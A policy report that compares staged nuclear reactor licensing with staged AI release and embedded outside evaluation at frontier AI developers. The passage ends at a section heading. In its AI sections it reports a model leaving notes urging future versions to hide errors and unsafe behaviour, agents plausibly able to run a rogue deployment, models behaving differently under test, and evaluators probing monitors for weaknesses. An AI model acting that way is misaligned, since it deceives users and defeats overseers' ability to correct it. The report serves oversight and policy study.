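Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the older American route, a company needs a construction permit to build a plant and later an operating licence to run it. The permit application includes a preliminary safety analysis, which must outline the start-up tests, according to the NRC's *Initial Plant Test Programs*. The final analysis comes with the licence application, when the plant may be nearly finished. This route is still in use. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026)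 reports that the NRC issued a permit on 9 November 2026 for a gas-cooled reactor planned by the chemical company Dow. Dow still needs an operating licence.

Vogtle 3 followed Part 52, which moves most of the argument to the period before construction. The company submits a final safety analysis detailed enough for the NRC to settle all the safety questions it must resolve before issuing a *combined licence* to build and operate. The licence lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass. eCFR's *Operation under a combined license*, the official online text of the rule, sets out what happens next:

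- The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading.
- Anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing.
- The request has to make an initial case that the plant fails one of the listed criteria and that the failure would leave the public without adequate protection.
- The plant may not operate until the NRC finds that it meets the criteria, a decision that the commissioners have delegated to NRC staff.

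Under Part 52, the NRC fixes the acceptance criteria before seeing any results, so the company cannot argue them down after spending billions and the NRC cannot easily tighten them. The drawback is that an objector whose concern falls outside those criteria has to petition for a change to the licence, and the plant may start while the NRC considers the petition unless the NRC orders immediate action. Part 50 gives the NRC a broader second review, but at a point when refusing a licence would waste a nearly finished plant. The NRC can also grant a low-power licence first, as it did at Shoreham, which adds a hold point before full power.

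Britain separates the design from the site more sharply. In a Generic Design Assessment, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design in increasing detail. If the design passes, they formally accept it, but this does not permit anyone to build it. To build, a company needs a site licence. The licence's standard conditions let ONR divide construction and commissioning into stages and forbid the company to begin the next stage without consent. At Hinkley Point C, ONR granted the site licence in November 2012 and accepted the design in December, but did not consent to the main concrete pour for the first reactor until 2018. During commissioning, ONR can also put a hold point between two power levels if it expects the test results to matter. Under Part 52, the firmest American hold point comes before fuel loading. After that, Southern Nuclear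 reviewed its own test results and notified the NRC as it began each phase.

American companies gained a third licensing route on 29 April 2026, when Part 53 took effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes Part 53 as less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which companies can still use instead. The NRC says Part 53 lets developers complete licensing in stages, but a combined licence under Part 53 still bans operation until the plant has met its criteria.

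The NRC is changing the speed of licensing more than the order of the steps. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings announced on or after 3 December 2026. The deadlines do not apply to hearings on the start-up of a plant with a combined licence. Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) reports that the NRC had also proposed a 553-page revision of its licensing rules in July.

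### The Department of Energy's reactor pilot programme

The US Department of Energy (DOE) can authorise research and demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. In August 2025 it chose 11 projects for a Reactor Pilot Program. President Trump had set a goal of bringing at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories to criticality by 4 July 2026. Although it is called a pilot, the programme mainly tests reactors, so it counts as staged approval in this report.

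Private developers have to pass five gates, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026): a partnership agreement, an agreement on the safety of the design, a preliminary safety analysis, a final safety analysis, and a review of whether the plant is ready to start. The companies pay all the costs, including the cost of dismantling the reactor.

DOE reported that four reactors had gone critical by the deadline. Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 was the first, on 4 June, followed by reactors from Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics. Department of Energy (2026) says that this exceeded the president's goal. However, the goal was for reactors outside the laboratories, and the Antares and Aalo reactors were both at Idaho National Laboratory. On 5 August, Oklo's Groves-1 in Texas became the fifth reactor to go critical. Freedom Bunker counts seven new designs that had gone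 critical by 22 November, including two outside DOE's pilot programmes, at a research centre in Nevada.

Mark-0 ran an early, *zero-power* test, producing just enough power to start a chain reaction. Such a test checks the physics calculations, the arrangement of the core and the control rods without producing much heat or needing a flow of coolant (New Atlas, *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical*, 2026). It does not test the cooling of a hot, working reactor. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 to make room for Mark-1, which should generate electricity at full output for half of 2027.

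Other projects are approaching that stage. In October, DOE approved a safety analysis for Radiant's Kaleidos, the first in the industry to cover full power. The reactor was in its readiness review in November. Radiant plans to go from first criticality to the equivalent of 60 days at full power in five phases. Oklo (2026) announced in November that DOE had cleared the last hold point for Groves-1 and allowed unrestricted operation. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) found no DOE announcement of this.

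The companies still need the NRC's approval to sell power commercially. A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 lets them cite a design's earlier authorisation by DOE or the military. They must show how the earlier work meets the NRC's requirements and account for any change in the design, hazards, site or safety assumptions. The Union of Concerned Scientists and others objected to the rule. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, commenters feared that DOE and the military tolerate different levels of risk and that secrecy could prevent civilian scrutiny. The NRC replied that it will still review every application independently and that its safety standards have not changed.

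### What makes an early stage informative

Starting a reactor gently is useful under three conditions:

- The early stage limits the harm if something goes wrong.
- Its results help predict what will happen at the next stage.
- The regulator can refuse to allow the next stage.

Reactors meet the condition about harm because fission products build up as the reactor produces energy. A mistake during a zero-power test can kill someone nearby, but it cannot contaminate a region the way a full-power accident can.

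Measurements at a tiny fraction of full power show how strongly each control rod acts, because in a cold core at very low power, doubling the total number of neutrons doubles the number at every point. As the power rises, the fuel heats up and absorbs more neutrons, the coolant expands, and xenon, a fission product that also absorbs neutrons, accumulates. Engineers calculate these effects in advance and compare the calculations with measurements at each power level. If the two disagree, the engineers have reason to stop before going higher. Westinghouse separated some of the effects by taking a one-fifth-scale reactor critical in August 2026 and again in September at 663°C.

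A regulator's power to refuse depends on the pressure it faces and the staff it has, as well as on the law. The two new Vogtle reactors cost about $36.8 billion, most of it spent before the NRC decided whether Vogtle 3 could load fuel. Criteria fixed in advance make such a late refusal easier to defend. DOE had a presidential deadline and its own stake in the programme's success. There is no evidence that it approved an unsafe test, but an agency in that position will find it harder to refuse. NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows", as FedScoop reports.

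### Staged release of AI models

AI developers also release some models in steps. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. In September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations and then, "over the coming days", to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

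Running a reactor at 5 percent power limits how severe an accident can be, whereas offering a model to 5 percent of its eventual users makes the worst single misuse less likely but no less severe, because the model is just as capable in each conversation. A small release does limit harms that need many users, such as a flood of fraudulent messages. Selecting users carefully further reduces the chance of deliberate misuse.

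A model can also cause serious harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, as the Hugging Face attack showed. It may reach the equivalent of a reactor's full power during training or its first internal tests. A hold point at public release comes too late to prevent such harm, so the first hold points would have to come before further training, before internal use and before the model gets internet access. Restricting what a model can reach, for example by running it in a sealed network, is closer to running a reactor at low power than restricting the number of customers is, as long as the network stays sealed.

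AI models are also harder to predict than reactors, although some measures of their performance change smoothly with scale. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, its researchers used models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power to accurately forecast GPT-4's average error in predicting text. They also forecast its results on part of a programming test. But on one task where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend. Engineers have no theory comparable to reactor physics for predicting which dangerous abilities will appear in the next model, or how it will use them.

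A limited release can also miss problems that appear once a model is public. Suppose a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations. A limited release with 10,000 conversations would have a 1 percent chance of revealing the failure, while a public release with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten failures daily. The users also change, and watching security teams repair their own software will not teach a developer much about how criminals would try to get around the model's safeguards. Astra's testers had its full cyber capabilities while the public had the restricted version, so neither stage showed what would happen if the public had the full capabilities. Unlike a reactor, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

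A few days between the first customers and a wide release is long enough to notice a broken service or an obvious safeguard failure, but too short to catch problems like Anthropic's April incident, which the company discovered three months later.

Neither release required approval from an American regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI designed the stages, judged the results and decided when to proceed. A company can decide not to move to the next stage, and a careful one will, but it also bears the commercial cost of waiting. Staged release would be closer to reactor licensing if an outside regulator could block the next stage. The regulator would still need criteria for stopping a release, written before the developer had customers waiting for it.

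Whether a developer can reverse a release depends mostly on who holds the model's *weights*, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run it. If only the developer has them, it can withdraw the model in minutes, but the effects of earlier use remain, including stolen data, working attack code and other models trained on its answers. In this respect the model is fairly similar to a reactor, which still needs cooling after it shuts down.

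Once a developer publishes the weights, or a thief does, nobody can recall the copies. Users can remove safeguards by further training, and a later correction reaches only those who choose to install it. Publication can have benefits. Hugging Face, for example, used open models to investigate the attack on its own systems. But unlike a reactor, a published model cannot be shut down, so the evidence has to come before publication. Developers can still proceed in stages. OpenAI published the smallest version of its GPT-2 text model in February 2019 and the largest in November, watching for misuse in between. Each publication was irreversible, but the company could have stopped before the next. A developer today could host a model for months before publishing it, though hosted use would not show what people do once they can remove the safeguards.

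### A safe plant and a safe approval rule

Even when staging works well, it provides evidence only about a particular plant. The 398 completed checks at Vogtle 3 are good evidence that the reactor matched its approved design. They do not show whether Part 52 makes reactors safer than Part 50 does, because the owners might have built an equally sound plant under either rule. By late November 2026, the only operating reactors built under Part 52 were the two new ones at Vogtle. Together they had about six reactor-years of commercial service, far too few to compare accident rates.

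More plants would help, but a perfect record among approved plants could have several causes. The rule might screen out dangerous designs, or only careful companies might apply. A demanding rule could also discourage a safe new plant and keep an older, more dangerous one running, and the approved plants' records would not show that harm. A rule requiring staged release of AI models could cause similar hidden harm.

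DOE calls its new route to authorisation "a shining example" of how regulatory reform can accelerate innovation. The early criticality tests support a claim about speed. Aalo went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in about eight months according to DOE, or ten according to Freedom Bunker. To find out whether DOE's route is also as safe as the NRC's, someone could give the same safety analyses to separate teams from both agencies and compare the faults they find, then track the defects that emerge after approval. Running Mark-1 at full power for six months would reveal a lot about Mark-1 but would not replace that comparison.

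## Pilots under way at frontier AI developers

During 2026, several AI developers let outsiders examine their unreleased models and the safeguards around them, usually for weeks or months. No law required this, and each company negotiated its own terms. These trials are the closest available evidence of what would happen if a regulator required every frontier developer to give outside evaluators access. Their value depends on what the evaluators may see and publish, and on whether anyone decided beforehand what would count as success.

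### Four companies in the spring

METR ran the broadest trial, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers 16 February to 16 March and examines the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might pursue aims that nobody gave them. Each company let METR study its most capable internal model, including the raw *chain of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. METR also saw non-public information, such as how the companies used these models themselves.

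METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. This finding is serious, but a regulator cannot learn from it whether the assessment made the four companies safer.

METR sent each company a private report, and the companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to a METR thread reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR added that, apart from the cases it pointed out, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions.

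### Anthropic's agreements with outside evaluators

Before the autumn arrangements, both companies made public promises. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, MercoPress reported. Its signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That wording could cover an evaluator who spends a year inside a company or one who reviews a finished document, so the details of each agreement matter more than the pledge.

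The companies and the evaluators disagreed about those details. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One source said Anthropic had since become more open in the talks, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

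On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other developers, but it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*).

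METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. This is an improvement on some of its earlier work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, relied on non-public evidence but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. Binding agreements also restrict the members of the embedded team, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what they are doing.

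The METR team has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

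The consulting firm Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that both partners expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, although the company says that pooled or government funding would be better.

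METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, but it has accepted access and tokens, in effect free use of the models, from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments made over the previous six months. Its donors include individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*.

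### What METR could publish in November

By early November, METR had reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report and completed a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a summary of what Anthropic removed. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

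Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier, which covered only narrow categories. The study may have run under separate terms. If it did not, the October terms protect publication less than they seem to. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

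Readers of the study therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. This matters more than usual because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A regulator with a legal right to see the full version could check the reasoning, but legislators and other developers, who would have to decide whether the finding applies to them, would still have to rely on METR's judgment.

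### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. It said they would see some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different points in its training. According to the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and by ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors have different tasks:

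- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. It has also preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests that OpenAI itself uses to check a model's alignment after the main part of its training.
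- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

All this concerns models in training and internal use, which a test shortly before release would miss. Earlier outside reviews usually took place near the end of development, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. Reviewing models earlier makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, because the main model involved was an internal prototype.

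METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected. However, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had argued that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

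### Apollo's pilot in detail

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months but did not say when they would begin, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Even if they had started on the day of the announcement, they would not finish until mid-March 2027, so for now the pilot is evidence only of what the two organisations agreed to.

The subject is *subversion*, attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms meant to keep it, or its successors, under human control. OpenAI has already published one worrying example. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Apollo will examine four claims:

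1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

Choosing the claims beforehand makes it harder for either side to redefine success later. It also fits OpenAI's own guidance on outside evaluations, which recommends that a report specify the claim under test and give evidence that the result is valid. The claims differ in how easily they could fail. One confirmed attempt would refute the third claim, but a weak test would let the second pass. The third claim also depends on the fourth. If models can hide their reasoning, six months of clean internal records could mean either that they attempted nothing or that nobody noticed their attempts. Apollo should therefore settle the fourth claim before relying heavily on the third.

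To examine these claims, Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, training records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and permission to query intermediate checkpoints. Access is limited to particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names.

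Apollo plans two reports, one on the incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect its conclusions and a reader's ability to judge them.

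A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against careless remarks and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a true and important statement out of the report when no record supports it. A count of these refusals would help a regulator judge whether the rule had mostly prevented errors or hidden problems.

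### Testing by the US government

The US government's own testing covers more developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dating from 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. The tests concern national security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical threats.

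CAISI's announcement gives the number of evaluations but not their results, their cost or how often a developer changed a product because of them. It is good evidence that government testers can repeatedly examine unreleased models at several companies. But CAISI did not say whether the 40 evaluations passed without incident, so readers cannot make even the simple calculation of which incident rates they rule out.

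In June 2026 President Trump added a second process, voluntary for developers, through Executive Order 14409. The order directs a small group of national security agencies to develop classified tests of advanced cyber abilities and to identify "covered frontier models" that reach a classified threshold. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

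The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework for these tests. It did not disclose the document, the measures or when companies would begin using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The document was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). It is unclear whether the White House has released it since.

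Secrecy has a justification, because publication would make the tests easier to pass and might help attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether the government set sensible thresholds in advance or applied them consistently. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, with staff who hold security clearances, assess the standards while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres do not depend on developers for money. The proposal would preserve secrecy and give legislators some independent assurance, but it would require more time and staff.

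CAISI's position is fragile. Congress has not given it permanent legal standing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the government pushed out its previous director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days in the job, and Chris Fall took over. Government testers may face political pressure even if they don't take developers' money.

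### The four trials compared

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff | Five developers by May 2026 |
| Duration | Four weeks | Announced in October 2026; no end date reported | Four months; no start date reported | Ongoing since 2024 |
| Access | Best internal models, raw reasoning, some non-public information | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, with three exclusions | Material relevant to four claims; staff chosen by OpenAI | Unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards |
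| What evaluators study | Risks from internal agents | Risks, incidents and practices | Subversion | National security risks |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment | METR takes no payment | Not reported | The government |
| Who may publish | METR; companies approved disclosure of non-public evidence | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Apollo, subject to redactions | CAISI announced totals, not individual results |
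| Success criteria fixed in advance | None reported | None reported | Four claims, but no reported thresholds | None reported |
| Comparison fixed in advance | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### Why start with the leading companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, asked the companies closest to the state of the art to try its most demanding audits first. The autumn arrangements follow that advice in part, since two leading developers have let evaluators in before anyone has agreed on standards. Starting with pilots makes practical sense because rules about redaction, staff interviews and access to training records are hard to write without experience, and a badly written rule does less damage in a six-person pilot than in a law.

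Evaluators inside a company may also notice trouble sooner. TecnoAndroid reports that many safety researchers, including some at Apollo, believe permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. That is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI's own staff gave early warnings and the company failed to act on them. Another observer would have helped only by persuading OpenAI's leaders to respond or by warning someone outside the company. A pilot could test this by recording how long the company takes to act on each warning from the evaluators.

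In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called Anthropic's agreement exactly the type of oversight that people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs considered it better than no access but argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He said some material would go unread because they would receive as many documents as employees do and also have to design their own tests. He wanted the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

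The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports Krell's concern. Greenblatt and two METR staff members spent six days on site and had so many records to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, the investigators acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and were much less reliable. Small teams can still find real faults, though they cannot show that few remain. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, also in three weeks, as METR reported in October.

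### Who controls the evidence

Mother Jones argues that the investigation is not truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors examine and can set different terms for each. It also notes that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which is a reason to check the magazine's reading against the terms themselves. Apollo's own account matches the magazine's on selection of staff and limits on access.

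Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls the assessors credible and welcomes the work, but he concludes that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. The criticism seems right, because employees' access is not normally limited to material relevant to four agreed claims.

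OpenAI says that access depends on what each evaluation needs, and that it gives assessors enough evidence and context to uncover failures the company had not anticipated. It calls this a first phase, with further embedded work to follow. Apollo also calls its pilot a first step and still wants access equal to an employee's, including records that a developer might prefer to hide. It considers OpenAI's permission to explain the limits of the work publicly essential to the agreement. That permission allows more honest reporting of a narrow pilot but does not broaden its findings.

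Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators more freedom, but its critics doubt their independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written a month before the company announced its terms, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify such reviewers. He also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic could take away any power it has.

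The October terms partly address this, because Anthropic gave up its veto over publication. They do not change the social ties, and no law prevents the company from ending a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank does not choose its regulator. METR says its report will describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

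Accenture and Goodfire have a different conflict of interest, which is financial. Accenture receives payment from the company it will evaluate and expects to build a business in the field. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a regulator should not treat an assessor designed to help the developer as equivalent to one designed to check on it. Pooled funding, which Anthropic itself prefers, would reduce the evaluator's financial dependence on the developer. Letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator would matter at least as much.

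### Feasibility

There is fairly strong evidence that these pilots are feasible. METR assessed four competing developers in the same period, teams at Anthropic and OpenAI finished useful work in three weeks, and CAISI has tested unreleased models dozens of times. At Anthropic, there is now, in principle, a legal route to publication that the company cannot veto, but the November assessment shows that heavy redaction is still possible.

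These results come from developers that agreed to take part, so a legal duty might meet more resistance from others. It would also require more evaluators. Six at each of eight developers would make 48, not counting those who test models shortly before release. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which saves time but makes the evidence from the two companies less independent, because METR will probably miss the same problems at both.

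Under the reported terms, evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, so the pilots cannot show whether staff would stay as candid if a requirement carried penalties. An extension could test this by giving one team the power to delay a specified, low-stakes step and comparing how readily staff answer questions before and after.

### Benefit

The vulnerabilities that METR found are evidence that the evaluations helped if the companies fixed them and would not have found them soon anyway. Finding the vulnerabilities doesn't establish either condition. A simple check would be for a company's safety staff to list every weakness they know of and seal the list before the evaluators arrive. Afterwards, an independent person could open the list, count how many of the evaluators' findings were new, and check a few months later how much the company had fixed.

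If two teams tested the same target separately, the overlap in their findings would give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. If one team finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four are the same, they have found 14 in all. The second team found four of the first team's ten, which suggests that its eight are about 40 percent of the total. If so, there are about 20 weaknesses, and six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. OpenAI has several assessors at once, so it could run this test in its first phase by giving two of them the same target.

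### Added risk

The pilots offer almost no evidence that outside evaluation leaves total risk unchanged, because none has an announced measure of the risks that evaluation might add. Their precautions include company computers and separate teams, which make it harder for secrets to leave Anthropic through METR, which had two security incidents earlier in the year. Neither company has announced a plan to test whether these precautions work.

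The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) addressed the danger of leaks more directly in an experiment that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents from the operator. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both parties approved the code before the encrypted test questions and model weights went in, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The test did not require Google to hand over the weights or AVERI to reveal its questions. The method suits a fixed list of questions, but it would not replace an evaluator who needs to read logs and interview engineers, and it does not confine an agent connected to the outside world.

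The pilots also provide very little experience. METR's spring trial covered four developers for 28 days, or about 0.3 developer-years, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will add another 0.3. Even if neither caused an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 4.7 incidents per developer-year under the zero-event formula.

Lesser events may be common enough to count. ITPro reports that California's attorney general, in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that figure, and there is no agreed definition that would apply to other developers. But if dozens of such events do occur, embedded evaluators could compare how often they happened before and after the evaluators arrived, counting any leaks or escapes that their own work caused. To make that comparison possible, the companies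 would have to preserve the earlier logs now.

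## Whether a few developers can stand for the industry

A pilot can have *internal validity*, meaning that it measures an effect correctly for the firms that took part, without having *external validity*, meaning that the result also holds for other firms. Suppose the evaluators at five developers counted every incident correctly and found that the requirement had not raised risk. The regulator would still have to show that the same result would hold at other developers.

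Extending a requirement can mean at least five different changes:

| Extension | What may differ from the pilot | What the regulator would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| To the remaining frontier developers | Security, safety staff, internal use of AI | The same facts about developers outside the pilot |
| To smaller, foreign or open-weight developers | Resources, legal reach, control of the model after release | Whether evaluators could get access, and what they would miss |
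| To later models | Abilities, and behaviour during tests | Whether the same safeguards hold against the new model |
| From volunteers to firms under compulsion | Willingness to cooperate | How a reluctant developer responds |
| From a few developers to all at once | Supply of evaluators, competition, reasons to evade | Effects that appear only at full scale |

Most general rules would make several of these changes at once. For example, if five volunteers tried a requirement in 2026 and a law imposed it on eight developers in 2028, every change except the second would occur.

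### Five of eight

The best argument for generalising from a few developers is that the industry is so small. If it has eight developers, the top of Brookings' estimate, and five take part in the pilot, only three are left unobserved. If none of the five has a serious problem with the requirement, at most three developers in the industry can have one.

Estimates of averages are also more precise when the sample covers much of the industry. The usual formulas for a margin of error assume that the sample is a tiny part of the population. When a regulator picks five developers at random from eight, the true margin of error is more than a third smaller than those formulas give.

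However, a problem at a single developer can be serious enough to matter. Suppose *k* of *N* developers have a problem that would make the requirement dangerous, such as a test network that cannot contain their best models. If the regulator picks *n* developers at random, the chance of missing every one with the problem is the number of ways to choose *n* developers from the sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *n* from all of them:

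C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

There are 56 ways to choose five developers from eight.

| Developers with the problem | Pilots that miss all of them | Chance of missing the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 56 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 6 of 56 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 1 of 56 | 1.8% |

Five developers chosen at random would therefore almost certainly include one with a common problem, but they would miss a problem that only one developer has more than a third of the time. One unusual developer may not change the industry's total number of near misses much, but it is enough to cause a catastrophe. Adding a sixth developer would cut the chance of missing a problem that only one developer has to 25 percent, and a seventh would cut it to 12.5 percent.

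These figures also depend on the pilot finding every problem at the developers that take part. If it finds such a problem only half the time, the chance of missing the single case rises from 37.5 to 69 percent.

The calculation does not apply to developers outside the group of eight, because none of them could have been picked. The same duty may be a much greater burden on a smaller company. The comprehension audit that Bodkin and colleagues propose would take about 150 hours of a company's time. A developer with thousands of employees would hardly notice this, but at a start-up with three safety researchers, it could take each of them more than a week. A foreign developer may be outside the regulator's jurisdiction. An open-weight developer can show evaluators its training records, but it has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers.

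### Who volunteers

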